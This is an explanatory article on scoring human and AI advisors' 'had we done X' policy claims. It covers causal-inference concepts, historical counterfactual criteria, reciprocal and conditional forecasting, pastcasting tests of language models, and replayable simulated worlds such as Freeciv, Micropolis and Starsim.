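# Scoring AI advisors on counterfactual policy judgements using replayable simulated worlds

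## Why a "had we done X" claim has no visible outcome

A counterfactual policy judgement is a statement about how events would have gone if someone had decided differently. Officials, economists and public inquiries make such judgements, and people now ask AI systems for them too. After an epidemic, for example, an advisor (a person, a team or an AI model) might tell a health minister that closing schools two weeks earlier would have halved infections. The claim compares the number of infections that followed the actual closing date with the number that would have followed an earlier one, but only the first number appears in any record. A simulated world makes both numbers observable, because a computer can return it to the earlier date, close the schools and run it forward again. Researchers have begun to score human and AI advisors on that basis.

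A policy acts on a unit, such as a patient, a school class or a country in one particular spring. Its effect on that unit is Y<sub>t</sub> − Y<sub>c</sub>, where Y<sub>t</sub> is the outcome if the unit gets the treatment and Y<sub>c</sub> is the outcome if it does not. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same unit, which Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference". In one of Holland's examples, a fourth grader spends a year on a new arithmetic programme. We can observe the child's test score at the end, but not the score the same child would have got on the standard programme. Anyone can flick a light switch on and off and compare the results, but the comparison works only if nothing else about the room has changed in between, and a person who had seen the light flicker on its own would trust it less. Such a comparison is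 less reliable for a country in an epidemic, because conditions there are much less stable.

The dispute over the timing of England's first COVID-19 lockdown is an example. Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, simulated the spring of 2020 with all restrictions introduced one week earlier. They estimated 74% fewer confirmed cases by 1 June and about 34,000 fewer deaths. Ireland (2025), in *Government response to COVID-19 was ‘too little too late’, inquiry concludes*, reported that the UK's public inquiry later estimated that locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths. Both figures come from models, the second is about a third lower, and nothing that happened in England in 2020 can show which is closer to the truth. No event could settle the argument at the time either, when the epidemiologist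 John Edmunds said the delay had led to many deaths and the health secretary, Matt Hancock, replied that the government had acted at the right moment.

The effect of school closures is even less clear. Ragonnet, Hughes and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the impact of school closures on the COVID-19 dynamics*, fitted a model to the epidemics of 74 countries and then reran it with schools open. Their central estimate was that closures reduced infections in 58 countries, but the whole 95% range of plausible values showed a reduction in only 11. Fukumoto, McClean and Nakagawa (2021), in *No causal effect of school closures in Japan*, compared similar municipalities, some with schools open and some with schools closed, and reported no effect. A reanalysis, *‘Not finding causal effect’ is not ‘finding no causal effect’*, then simulated closures that halved infections and applied the same design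 and sample size. The simulated effect was hardly ever statistically significant. The original study therefore could neither confirm nor refute an advisor's claim that closing schools halved infections in Japan.

### Three questions in one sentence

One difficulty is that "closing schools early halves infections" can raise three different questions, which have different answers and need different evidence. The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes them as seeing, doing and imagining.

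A *natural conditional*, written P(Y | X), is a question about Y given that X is observed rather than imposed to answer the question. An example is how many people caught the disease in epidemics where schools happened to close early. The answer mixes the effect of closing with the reasons for closing, since governments that shut schools early may be richer, more frightened, or facing a worse outbreak.

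An *interventional question* leaves those reasons out. It is about what happens on average if someone makes the schools close early, whatever the government would otherwise have done. Pearl writes this as P(Y | do(X)), and researchers usually estimate it with a randomised trial.

A *unit-level counterfactual* concerns one history. For example, given the date the schools actually closed and everything that followed, how many infections would this country have had this spring if they had closed earlier? The minister's advisor seems to have been answering this question, judging by the words "would have".

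*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) describes a made-up drug for a disease to which a quarter of patients are naturally resistant. On the drug, every resistant patient survives and every other patient dies. Doctors prescribe it mainly to people with a certain symptom, which only resistant patients ever have. In the records, 74% of those who took the drug survived, against 32% of those who did not. Yet if a health official gave the drug to everybody, 25% would survive, and if the official withheld it from everybody, 40% would. Of the patients who did not take the drug and died, about 2% would have lived had they taken it. All of these numbers are correct, but an advisor who relied on the survival records to tell the official whether to give everybody the drug would recommend a policy that causes more deaths.

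The phrase "had the schools closed earlier" is also ambiguous. It can mean that the decision changes but everything before it stays the same, or that the past was different too, for example that a more alarming February led the government to close the schools earlier. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) compares the two readings. In the first, which is Pearl's, an outside action alters the actual course of history with as little other change as possible. Policy advice needs this reading because a minister can change a closing date but not the events of the preceding February.

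### A policy with no average effect

Even a perfect interventional answer may contain no information about a particular history. Suppose a hidden condition R holds with probability 0.5. With the policy, the outcome is good only if R holds, and without it, only if R does not hold. For example, the policy might be closing schools, and R might mean that the virus spreads mainly in classrooms. If R holds, closing schools stops the outbreak. Otherwise, it sends children to stay with their grandparents, who fall ill.

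| | Schools close | Schools stay open |
|---|---|---|
| R holds | good outcome | bad outcome |
| R does not hold | bad outcome | good outcome |

Closing schools gives a good outcome with probability 0.5, and so does leaving them open. The average effect is therefore zero, and a large enough randomised trial would confirm it. In a country where the schools stayed open and the outcome was good, only one cell of the table fits: R did not hold, and closing the schools would certainly have made the outcome bad. In a country where the schools stayed open and the outcome was bad, closing them would certainly have made it good. An advisor who knew only the average effect, however exactly, could not tell either country's minister whether closing the schools would have changed the outcome.

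The same pattern appears in published medical examples. Mueller and Pearl (2021), in *Personalized Decision Making*, describe a trial in which 10% of patients die on the drug and 10% die on the placebo. The drug may do nothing to anyone, or it may save a tenth of the patients and kill another tenth, and the trial cannot distinguish these possibilities. Outside evidence sometimes can. If all patients survived when they were free to choose, both those who took the drug and those who avoided it, then the drug must affect some of them. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) compares two treatments for a disease that half of untreated patients survive. One treatment cures 60% of patients and leaves the rest with their original odds. The other cures 80% and kills 20% through an allergic reaction. Survival is 80% with either treatment, but half of the people the allergic reaction kills would have lived without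 treatment.

Answering a unit-level question takes three steps, which Pearl calls abduction, action and prediction. Abduction means inferring the hidden state from what happened (schools were open and the outcome was good, so R was absent). Action means changing the decision while keeping the hidden state fixed. Prediction means working out what follows.

The evidence usually narrows down the hidden state without fully determining it. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives the example of a commuter who picks one of two routes each morning. Half of all days are bad days, when both routes jam. Each route independently has an accident with probability 1/2, and on a good day a route jams only if it has one. This morning the commuter took one route, sat in traffic, and wants to know whether the other would have been clear. Without taking the jam into account, the chance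 is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, because it requires a good day and no accident on the other route. But the jam leaves three equally likely explanations: a good day with an accident on the chosen route, a bad day with an accident there, and a bad day without one. The chance of a good day is therefore 1/3, and the chance that the other route would have been clear is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6.

Someone who skips abduction gets 1/4, which answers the interventional question instead of the one the commuter asked. Test writers also overlook this step. *Executable Counterfactuals* (Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues, 2025) points out that many tests of counterfactual reasoning in language models disclose every relevant fact in the prompt. The model then has nothing to infer and can simply redo the calculation with a new input.

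According to the same textbook, two models of the world can predict the same result for every possible intervention and still give different answers about what would have happened in a given case. Experiments alone therefore cannot always settle unit-level claims, and Bareinboim and colleagues note that the statistician Philip Dawid has doubted whether such claims mean anything. This doubt has much less force in a simulator, because the program fixes the mechanism, including hidden conditions. The question of what would have happened then has a definite answer, though the answer is about the program.

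### What rests on these claims

Recommendations also depend on counterfactuals. An advisor who says "close the schools now" expects a worse result from leaving them open, but once the minister has acted, only one of the two outcomes can be observed. Lessons drawn afterwards depend on counterfactuals too, because "next time, close earlier" assumes that closing earlier would have worked better last time.

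The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, raised this problem with researchers in its *Proposers Day Notification for Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* (2017). IARPA observed that lessons for the future are very often based on judgements about what would have worked in the past, and that these lessons become best practice over time. It listed examples including business cases, military debriefings, medical case studies and transport accident investigations. Hardly anyone had measured whether the judgements were accurate. The FOCUS program that followed turned to simulations because, as IARPA put it, "we can't re-run history in the real world".

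### Running a world again

Three terms describe how a simulated world gets around the problem, and *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026), a forecasting test that uses simulated worlds, uses all three. A *snapshot* is the saved state of the world at one moment, such as every simulated person on day 20 of an epidemic and whether each is infected. A *seed* is the number that fixes the program's random draws, such as who meets whom and who catches what, so the same snapshot with the same seed gives the same run. A *replay* is one run forward from the snapshot under a given seed. Suppose an evaluator makes 1,000 replays with different seeds and the schools open, and the hospitals overflow in 300 of them. The true probability of overflow in that world is then about 0.3. If the hospitals overflow in only 120 of another 1,000 replays with the schools closed, closing them lowers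 the probability by about 18 percentage points. This comparison answers the interventional question, but a unit-level answer takes more care, because the evaluator has to carry the chance events of one particular run over into the altered one.

The *Brier score*, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, can be used to score an advisor against such answers. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. An advisor who gives an event a probability of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and an advisor who always says 0.5 always scores 0.25.

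*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies. If an advisor gives 70% to each of twenty claims, about fourteen should turn out true. But calibration alone doesn't make an advisor informative. In the earlier example with the hidden condition R, suppose we ask two advisors about many countries where the schools stayed open, and whether closing them would have led to a good outcome. One says 50% every time, which matches the frequency, and scores 0.25. The other infers R from how each country fared, says 0% or 100%, and scores zero. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second tells ministers anything about their own countries.

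Scoring is easy in that toy world because whoever drew up the table knows R. For policy advice, it is an open question which "had we done X" claims anyone can score, whether real history can supply any of the answers or only a simulated world can, and how far a minister who has to act in the real world can rely on a good score from a simulated one.

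## What can be checked in real history without a rerun

Real history never shows what would have happened under a policy that wasn't adopted, so a "had we done X" claim can't be scored directly. People can instead judge the reasoning behind the claim, estimate the missing outcome from similar places, or score the advisor on a related question that does have an answer.

### Rules for judging a historical what-if

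Anyone who names a cause relies on a what-if, though the historian E. H. Carr dismissed what-ifs as parlour games. To say that George W. Bush's beliefs caused the Iraq War is to say that a president with other beliefs would probably not have gone to war. *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science* (Fearon, 1991) observes that political scientists routinely test causal claims this way, by imagining a case in which the supposed cause is absent. Disputes about which cause mattered most then depend on which imagined case is more plausible.

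In 1996 the political scientists Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin proposed six criteria for settling such arguments. Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, revised them, using among other examples the claim that the United States would not have invaded Iraq in 2003 if Al Gore had won the 2000 election. Here are the original six, applied to that claim:

| Criterion | What the analyst must do | The Gore claim |
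|---|---|---|
| Clarity | State exactly what changes and what follows | Gore wins Florida in 2000, and there is no US invasion of Iraq by the end of 2003 |
| Logical consistency | Spell out linking assumptions that fit the changed past and each other | Gore has different advisors and different relations with Congress |
| Minimal rewriting | Alter as few established facts as possible | A few disputed ballots are enough |
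| Fit with theory | Use well-established generalisations | There are few about how leaders decide on war |
| Fit with statistics | Use well-established statistical patterns | It is unclear which statistics would bear on one president's decision |
| Testable implications | Check the same reasoning on other, real cases | A chance change of leader should alter the odds of war elsewhere |

Levy cites a study relevant to the last row. Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken compared assassination attempts that killed a leader with attempts that failed, reasoning that luck decides whether an attempt succeeds. Successful attempts changed the likelihood of war. So leaders do matter to war in general, but we can't infer from this whether replacing Bush with Gore would have mattered in 2003.

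Some political scientists think the 2003 Iraq war would not have happened if Al Gore had been president. The review *Ideology, Realpolitik, and US Foreign Policy* sets out the usual view that, if the war required Bush and his neoconservative advisors, a Gore presidency would have been enough to prevent it. Harvey (2012) attacked that view in *President Al Gore and the 2003 Iraq War*. In a book on the same question, Harvey examined Gore's beliefs, his likely advisors, public opinion and the failures of US intelligence, and concluded that Gore would probably have gone to war too. As the political scientist Elizabeth Saunders put it, Harvey's case relies on structural factors that would have been the same under either president. A post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva objected that Democrats' reactions once Bush had put Iraq on the agenda are a poor guide to whether Gore would have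 put it there. Both sides start from the same small change to history and offer evidence, so we cannot use the six criteria to decide which is right.

The criteria are better at exposing bad arguments than at showing whether a conclusion is true. The economic historian Robert Fogel claimed that the American economy would have grown almost as fast in the nineteenth century without railways, partly because other technologies, including the car, would have developed in their place. Jon Elster replied that a country able to build cars would also have been able to build railways. His reply removed one of Fogel's reasons but did not show that Fogel's conclusion was false. An advisor can likewise reach the right answer by a bad argument, or the wrong one by an argument that meets all six criteria.

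Minimal rewriting, the rule that a counterfactual should change as little of history as possible, is awkward for policy advice. Virmajoki (2020), in *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals*, argues that a far-fetched change can still reveal a genuine cause, and that the rule is useful mainly because far-fetched changes leave us with no real cases for comparison. Some historians would go further and admit only options that decision-makers considered at the time. That would exclude options that nobody in the government considered, and an advisor is often most useful for noticing those.

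Levy adds that we should trust a what-if less the further it runs from the original change. If an argument has five steps, each 80% likely given the one before, the whole chain has about a one-in-three chance of holding (0.8<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.33). History may also return to its old course. Many accounts treat a Vietcong attack on the US base at Pleiku in 1965 as an important cause of American escalation in Vietnam. The national security advisor McGeorge Bundy disagreed. He said that "Pleikus are like streetcars", meaning that another would soon have come along. An advisor's claim that closing schools earlier would have prevented a wave of infections could fail for a similar reason, because ministers who closed them earlier might also have reopened them earlier.

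### How experts treat near misses

Experts' judgements about counterfactuals also tend to follow their politics. In *Counterfactual History*, Tetlock (2015) described asking experts in the early 1990s whether the Soviet Union would still exist if Ronald Reagan had never been president. Conservatives tended to say yes and liberals tended to say no. The answers tracked ideology so closely that the question could have been an item on an ideology scale. Both groups agreed that Reagan had nearly died in the 1981 assassination attempt, but they disagreed about what would have happened without him, which nobody can observe. Tetlock compared this to running experiments in which "you always get to invent the data in the control group".

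A *close-call counterfactual* is a claim that history nearly went another way. In earlier studies, Tetlock had found that experts were more willing to accept such claims when they helped the experts' own theories. Those whose forecasts had failed often said they had almost been right, but those whose forecasts had come true seldom conceded they had almost been wrong.

Asking people to imagine alternatives more carefully reduces some biases and creates others. In a 2005 experiment, Tetlock asked some forecasters to think about other ways events could have turned out, and they remembered their own earlier predictions more accurately than forecasters who weren't asked to. In experiments on the Cuban missile crisis, Tetlock's team asked people when a peaceful ending had become inevitable, or when every violent ending had become impossible. The two sets of answers should mirror each other, and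 they roughly did. But when people first pictured particular ways the crisis could have escalated, such as a collision between a Soviet submarine and an American destroyer, their probabilities for peaceful and violent endings added up to well over 100%.

Allowing for near misses can change who looks like a good forecaster. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues examined forecasts that specialists and generalists made in 1988 and 1997 about events up to 25 years ahead. Specialists were better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting changes to borders. The researchers then rescored the forecasts as if certain near misses had happened. If Iran had acquired a bomb before 2022, the specialists' advantage would have been larger, and if there had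 been a nuclear war, it would have disappeared. Someone still has to judge which near misses were close enough to count, because actual outcomes can't settle that question.

### Estimating the missing outcome from other places

A statistician can avoid some of this by using other places for comparison. In *synthetic control*, a common method, the analyst takes a weighted average of places that did not adopt a policy. The weights are chosen so that, in the years before the policy, the average closely tracks the place that did adopt it. After the policy starts, the average estimates what would have happened in that place without it.

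The best-known example is Proposition 99, an anti-smoking programme that Californian voters approved in 1988, which raised the cigarette tax and paid for health campaigns. Alberto Abadie, Alexis Diamond and Jens Hainmueller built a synthetic California from five other states: about a third Utah, almost a quarter Nevada, and the rest Montana, Colorado and Connecticut. Cigarette sales in synthetic California closely matched those in the real state until the programme began. By 2000, Californians were buying about 26 fewer packs per person each year than the synthetic version predicted. To see whether chance could explain the gap, the researchers applied the same procedure to each of 38 other states that had passed no such law. None diverged as sharply from its synthetic version, relative to how closely the two had matched before.

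That is strong evidence against an advisor who says the programme did nothing. But the advisor's score would depend on an estimate that assumes nothing else changed smoking in California alone after 1988. The method also works best for estimating what would have happened without a policy that somebody adopted. To estimate what would have happened if England had locked down a week earlier, an analyst would need places that closely resembled England and did lock down a week earlier, and there may not be any.

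*When History Misleads* summarises a warning that Gary King and Langche Zeng gave political scientists: if a counterfactual lies far outside the observed data, the conclusion depends on the choice of model. Suppose we have data only on school closures of up to four weeks, and that two weeks of closure cut infections by about 10% and four weeks by about 20%. In one model, each week removes another 5 percentage points. In a second, each week removes about 5.3% of the infections that remain. Within the range of the data, the two models differ by less than half a percentage point, so no realistic dataset could distinguish them. But for a sixteen-week closure, the first predicts an 80% reduction and the second a 58% reduction.

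An evaluator who used either model as the answer key would reward advisors for sharing that model's assumptions. King and Zeng therefore advise analysts to check how far a question lies from the data before fitting any model. An evaluator can use this check to decide which questions to drop, but these may include the ones that matter most, since ministers often want advice on measures nobody has tried.

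### Paying forecasters to predict each other

In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues proposed a way to score forecasts without knowing the outcome. The organiser recruits forecasters with good track records and divides them into two panels that cannot communicate. Each forecaster earns more the closer their estimate is to the other panel's median. A forecaster who expects the other panel to work hard and get close to the truth does best by doing the same.

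The researchers first tested the method on questions that did have answers. In June 2021, they asked 1,284 online participants to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather. They randomly assigned the participants to three groups:

- The first group competed for $100 prizes for accuracy, which the researchers described as a Brier score.
- The second competed for the same prizes by trying to match a panel of *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments.
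- The third could win $100 only by lottery.

The researchers then measured everyone's errors against the real outcomes, on a scale where lower is better. The median was −0.53 in the Brier group, −0.52 in the reciprocal group and −0.34 in the lottery group. The difference between the first two was well within chance. On a second measure, which used the whole range of values each person gave, the Brier group did somewhat better than the reciprocal group (−0.61 against −0.51). So trying to match a good panel made people about as accurate as trying to match reality, or slightly less so.

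In the second study, two teams of about a dozen top forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 in 2020, first as things stood that summer and then with each of 13 policies imposed immediately nationwide. The difference between the two numbers is the policy's estimated effect. The forecasters expected a package of compulsory masks, free masks for everyone and a three-week stay-at-home order to save the most lives, more than 40,000. The best single measure was the stay-at-home order, followed by a ban on gatherings of more than ten people and a mask mandate, which they expected to save about 30,000 lives. A $20 billion vaccine prize came last of the 13. The two teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83, where 1 would mean the same order.

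The first study offers less support than it seems to for treating this agreement as a sign that the ranking was right. In that study, participants tried to match superforecasters who were themselves competing for accuracy against real outcomes. In the COVID-19 study, each team tried to match the other, and neither would ever be scored against a real outcome. The teams also drew on the same kinds of published models and news stories, so they could easily make the same mistakes. Their combined median forecast for 2020, without any new policy, was 280,000 deaths, but the actual number was just under 379,000. That error was about the course of the epidemic, not the effect of a policy, but the same people used the same evidence to estimate policy effects.

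The incentives are also imperfect. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that if all forecasters expect each other to answer "zero", then "zero" wins the prize. Their remedy is to recruit people known to work hard and have them work in large teams. Forecasters also have a reason to leave out information that the other panel lacks. In a survey after the COVID-19 study, 12 of the 19 respondents said they had always reported their exact beliefs, and the other seven said they sometimes had not.

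Later research gave the ranking mixed support. It supported the forecasters' view that contact tracing and banning only large gatherings did relatively little, but several studies found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, the forecasters' favourite single measure. The researchers note that the order they described was stricter than most real American ones. This is a reasonable defence, but it means the later studies cannot settle whether the forecasters were right. Reciprocal scoring measures how well an advisor predicts informed opinion, so an advisor who correctly sees that informed opinion is wrong will lose money by saying so.

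Scoblic, Karvetski and Tetlock (2021), in *Did Sino-American Relations Have to Deteriorate?*, acknowledge a similar limitation. They interviewed 15 experts on US–China relations, sorted their opinions into four schools of thought, and estimated how each school's forecasts would change if certain past events had gone differently. For example, they put the most hawkish school's probability that China would lash out militarily within ten years at 39%, and estimated that it would be 32% if the United States had pressed Taiwan harder to build up its defences. They call this a "silver" standard because it measures how much a changed past would alter analysts' beliefs, not what would really have happened. It can still show that two sides are arguing over a decision that, by their own reasoning, made little difference.

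### Forecasts that depend on a decision

Another approach is to ask for forecasts before the decision. An advisor forecasts how many people will die if the government introduces a mask mandate and how many will die if it does not. After the decision, the evaluator scores the forecast that matches what the government did and discards the other. Every score is then based on a real outcome, so this seems better than asking panels to agree.

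The trouble is that governments don't choose policies at random. Karger and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who is convinced that masks save lives but thinks a mandate is most likely to pass if the epidemic gets worse. That forecaster should predict more deaths with a mandate than without one. To see how large the distortion can be, suppose a severe and a mild winter are equally likely, and a mandate always cuts deaths by 10%:

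| | Chance of a mandate | Deaths with a mandate | Deaths without a mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe winter | 80% | 360,000 | 400,000 |
| Mild winter | 20% | 180,000 | 200,000 |

If we learn that the government has introduced a mask mandate, there is an 80% chance that the winter is severe, so we should expect 0.8 × 360,000 + 0.2 × 180,000 = 324,000 deaths. If it has not, we should expect 0.2 × 400,000 + 0.8 × 200,000 = 240,000. These are the best possible forecasts, and an advisor who gives them will earn the best possible expected score. The mandate saves 30,000 lives on average, but a minister who subtracts one forecast from the other will conclude that it kills 84,000 people.

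The advisor answered two natural conditionals, but the minister read the difference between them as the answer to an interventional question. Karger and colleagues solve this problem by asking what would happen if the government imposed the policy immediately and everything else stayed the same at first. The forecaster then doesn't have to think about the politics that might lead to a mandate. However, if the government never imposes the policy that way, there is no outcome to score the answer against, which is why Karger and colleagues needed reciprocal scoring.

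Randomising some decisions would solve the problem while still using real outcomes. Suppose the government commits in advance to deciding a random tenth of cases by coin toss and the rest as usual. The advisor forecasts deaths assuming the coin decides, once for heads (a mandate) and once for tails (no mandate). The evaluator scores only the cases that the coin decided. In the example above, a coin toss contains no information about the winter, so the best forecasts are 270,000 and 300,000, and the difference is the true average effect.

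With this method, nine forecasts in ten go unscored, and the government has to follow the coin toss even when it has strong reasons not to. Few ministers would agree to that in an epidemic, though they might for smaller decisions, such as which towns get a new programme first. Even then, evaluators can score only claims about average effects, not claims about what would have happened in a particular town.

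Tetlock used the Iraq War to ask whether an advisor who did well on the branch of history that happened should be trusted more about the one that didn't. If some forecasters had correctly predicted, before the invasion, the sectarian conflict that followed, Tetlock thought their record would lend some support to their claims about what would have happened without an invasion. The political scientist Robert Axelrod replied that it depends on the knowledge involved. Someone who understands Iraqi politics may be right about Iraq on both branches but know little about what Washington would do. Axelrod's reply seems right, and it implies that a score on one branch is weak evidence about the other unless judging both requires the same knowledge.

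### Forecasting the past from frozen sources

Waiting for decisions and outcomes is slow, so researchers who test AI models often prefer *pastcasting*. They choose a date in the past, give the model only documents saved by that date, and ask it to forecast events that have since happened. They can score the answers immediately and repeat the test with another model under the same conditions.

Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) built a test of this kind in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, using 1,417 questions from October 2025 that all had answers by the end of that December. Many concerned government policy, diplomacy and court cases. For each question, the researchers saved about 10,000 web pages, which the models could search as if they were online. Of four leading models at the time, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score (0.131) and Grok 4.20 the worst (0.165).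 The researchers' own system, which used techniques such as averaging several runs, scored 0.119 on a slightly smaller set of questions.

Even when the documents are frozen, a model may know about later events from its training. Claude Opus 4.7 had training data up to January 2026, and Liptay and colleagues noticed that its forecasts seemed to use knowledge from after October 2025. A model that remembers the answer can score very well without any skill at forecasting. Evaluators therefore need new questions for each generation of models, which makes it harder to compare new models with old ones.

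Pastcasting can still reveal weaknesses that matter for policy advice. Experienced human forecasters examined 130 questions on which Claude Opus 4.6 had done especially badly, and found serious errors of strategic reasoning in 24. Often the model had misjudged what leaders wanted or whether they would carry out their threats. For example, a union of Nigerian university staff had begun a two-week warning strike and was threatening an indefinite one. The model put the probability of a nationwide strike of at least a week at 72%, largely because it took the union president's threats at face value. The researchers' own system took account of progress in the negotiations and put it at 30%. The union suspended the warning strike after nine days, and in December it signed an agreement with the government that included a 40% pay rise. The Brier scores were 0.52 for the model and 0.09 for the researchers'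 system.

But suppose the Nigerian government asks whether the union would have gone on strike without the pay rise. Neither score can be used to answer that, because both forecasts covered everything that might happen that autumn, including any offer the government might make. A model could have been almost certain that there would be no strike, and earned a nearly perfect score, while being wrong about whether the pay rise made any difference.

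## Choosing a simulated world

A simulated world can supply the answers that history withholds, but not every simulator is suitable. An evaluator should look for five properties:

- The evaluator can take a snapshot at any moment and fork it, which means running several futures from it.
- The same seed always gives the same run. Otherwise nobody can check an answer or trace an error.
- The evaluator can change one policy and leave everything else alone.
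- The world is complicated enough that an advisor can't find the answer in a manual or work it out with a simple formula.
- A thousand replays are affordable. If an event has a true probability of 0.3, its share of 1,000 replays will usually be within 3 percentage points of that. With 20 replays, the margin is about 20 points.

Researchers have used or proposed three kinds of world: strategy and city-building games, agent-based models (programs that simulate every individual in a population), and societies whose members are language models.

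| | Games | Agent-based models | Language-model societies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save and fork | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the program stores every action |
| Same seed, same run | Yes, sometimes after repairs | Yes | Usually not |
| Change one policy | Edit the saved game, within the game's own rules | Change the same things a ministry would | Announce almost anything in words, with less control over its effects |
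| Answer hard to look up | Yes, if the evaluator alters the rules | Only if the model is fairly detailed | Yes, except perhaps for an advisor built on the same model |
| A thousand replays | Minutes to hours | Affordable | Very expensive for a large population |

### Strategy and city games

Freeciv is an open-source game in the style of the Civilization series. Each player leads a civilization, founding cities, researching technologies, making treaties and fighting wars. *CivRealm* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced software that lets AI agents play Freeciv. The full game has 87 technologies, 68 kinds of building, 52 kinds of military and civilian unit and six forms of government. Qi and colleagues estimate that the number of possible states grows from 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>650</sup> during a game. Players also see only what their own units and cities have discovered, and revolts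 can create new players partway through, so no advisor could calculate how a game will end.

Lee and colleagues used CivRealm for games between five civilizations, all controlled by Freeciv's built-in AI. They saved eight games at turn 60 and ran each forward 1,000 times to turn 210. The 8,000 runs took about three hours on 27 cloud machines and filled 92 gigabytes. Five runs crashed, and each crashed again at the same turn when the researchers repeated it, as should happen if the seed determines the run. In an earlier version of the test, they changed policies by editing the saved game, turning a civilization into a republic in one experiment and adding 500 gold to its treasury in another.

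Micropolis is the open-source release of the original SimCity, which simulates a city's traffic, crime, pollution and land values. It is much faster than Freeciv. Ten game years take about a tenth of a second, so Lee and colleagues could run 1,000 replays from one snapshot in under two minutes. They first had to repair the program, because it took a new random seed from the computer's clock every time it loaded a city. Because the code is open, they could fix this and publish the repaired version. Evaluators can't do the same with Civilization V, the commercial game that forecasters in IARPA's FOCUS program read reports about.

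The version of Micropolis that Lee and colleagues used is less useful for testing policy advice. Its cities had no mayor. Transport, police and fire services were always funded at 100%, and a city's money had no effect on anything. To ask about a tax cut, an evaluator would have to restore the mayor's role.

The main weakness of games is that their designers invented the rules. Freeciv's designers, for example, chose how much a republic helps trade so that the game would be enjoyable. An advisor who understands real republics could therefore do worse than one who remembers the manual. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their simulators are probably in the training data of language models. CivRealm partly remedies this by letting evaluators change the rules and generate new maps. The advisor then has to infer how this world works from its history, as an advisor in the real world must.

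Freeciv's rule-based opponents are also a limitation, because they have only the responses that a programmer gave them. In the earlier version of the test, Lee and colleagues warn that skill at predicting these opponents may not carry over to opponents who adapt as people do. A real government that faces a new tariff, for example, might retaliate, find other customers or wait for the next election.

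### Agent-based models

An agent-based model has rules for individuals but none for the population as a whole. Starsim, an open-source disease simulator, is an example. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (Klein, Abeysuriya et al., 2024) describes Starsim's population as a table with one row per person and columns for facts such as age, sex and whether the person is infected. At each step, the program works out who meets whom, who infects whom and who recovers, and these events together make up the epidemic.

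Small changes to the rules can have large effects on the total number of infections. In the worlds that Lee and colleagues built with Starsim, 5,000 people each have about six contacts a day and an infection lasts ten days on average, so an infected person has about 60 contacts while infectious. If each contact has a 3% chance of passing on the disease, an early case infects about 1.8 other people (60 × 0.03). If the chance is 6.5%, an early case infects about 3.9. By day 20, 431 people had caught the disease in the 3% world and 3,994 in the 6.5% world, so slightly more than doubling the chance of transmission led to about nine times as many infections.

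The same policy can also work in one of these worlds and fail in the other. Suppose that on day 21 half the population receives a vaccine that cuts the risk from each contact by 95%. In the slower epidemic, more than 90% of people are still uninfected, and the vaccine lowers the number of people each case infects from about 1.6 to about 0.9, so the outbreak starts to shrink. In the faster epidemic, four people in five have already been infected, so the vaccine comes too late to prevent most of the harm. The advantage of vaccinating early follows from the program's rules about contacts and infection, without a separate rule for it.

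These models are closer to policy than games because evaluators can change the same things that ministers can. Starsim can group contacts into layers, such as home, school, work and community. To simulate school closures, the evaluator removes the school layer and leaves the others unchanged. Starsim also builds on Covasim, which researchers widely used during the COVID-19 pandemic to evaluate testing, isolation and vaccination (Ferencz, Keeling and colleagues, 2026, *The Epi-LLM Framework*).

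Changing only the policy is hard, even in a program that is deterministic given its seed, because most epidemic simulators take all their random numbers from one list. If a vaccine prevents an infection, the program's next decision uses the number that would have set the length of that illness. From then on, random outcomes may differ for everyone between the treated and untreated runs. Klein and colleagues point out that a purely beneficial vaccine can then seem to have made an epidemic worse. Starsim avoids this by giving each kind of decision its own list and each person a fixed place in it. For some applications, this reduced the number of runs needed for a given precision more than tenfold.

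The individuals in such a model can be companies or hospitals instead of patients. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) used *SOCIOVERSE2*, a platform for simulating societies, to model how China buys medicines for its public hospitals. The government sets rules and price ceilings, companies bid, and hospitals report how much they need. The simulated participants learned their strategies by trial and error in 325 markets reconstructed from historical records. An evaluator could ask an advisor how a lower ceiling would affect prices, a question a real procurement agency might ask.

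The answers in a simple agent-based model may be too easy to work out. In the Starsim worlds without a vaccine, a forecast from textbook epidemic equations was more accurate than 17 of the 24 language models that Lee and colleagues tested, so an advisor could earn a good score there by solving the equations. The evaluator can make this harder by adding schools, households, age groups or changes in behaviour until the textbook forecast is no longer accurate.

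### Societies of language-model agents

Simulations that use rules to govern each person's behaviour leave out most of what people do. The simulated people in the Starsim worlds above, for example, never read the news, distrust a minister or copy a neighbour. Some researchers therefore use language models to make the simulated people's decisions.

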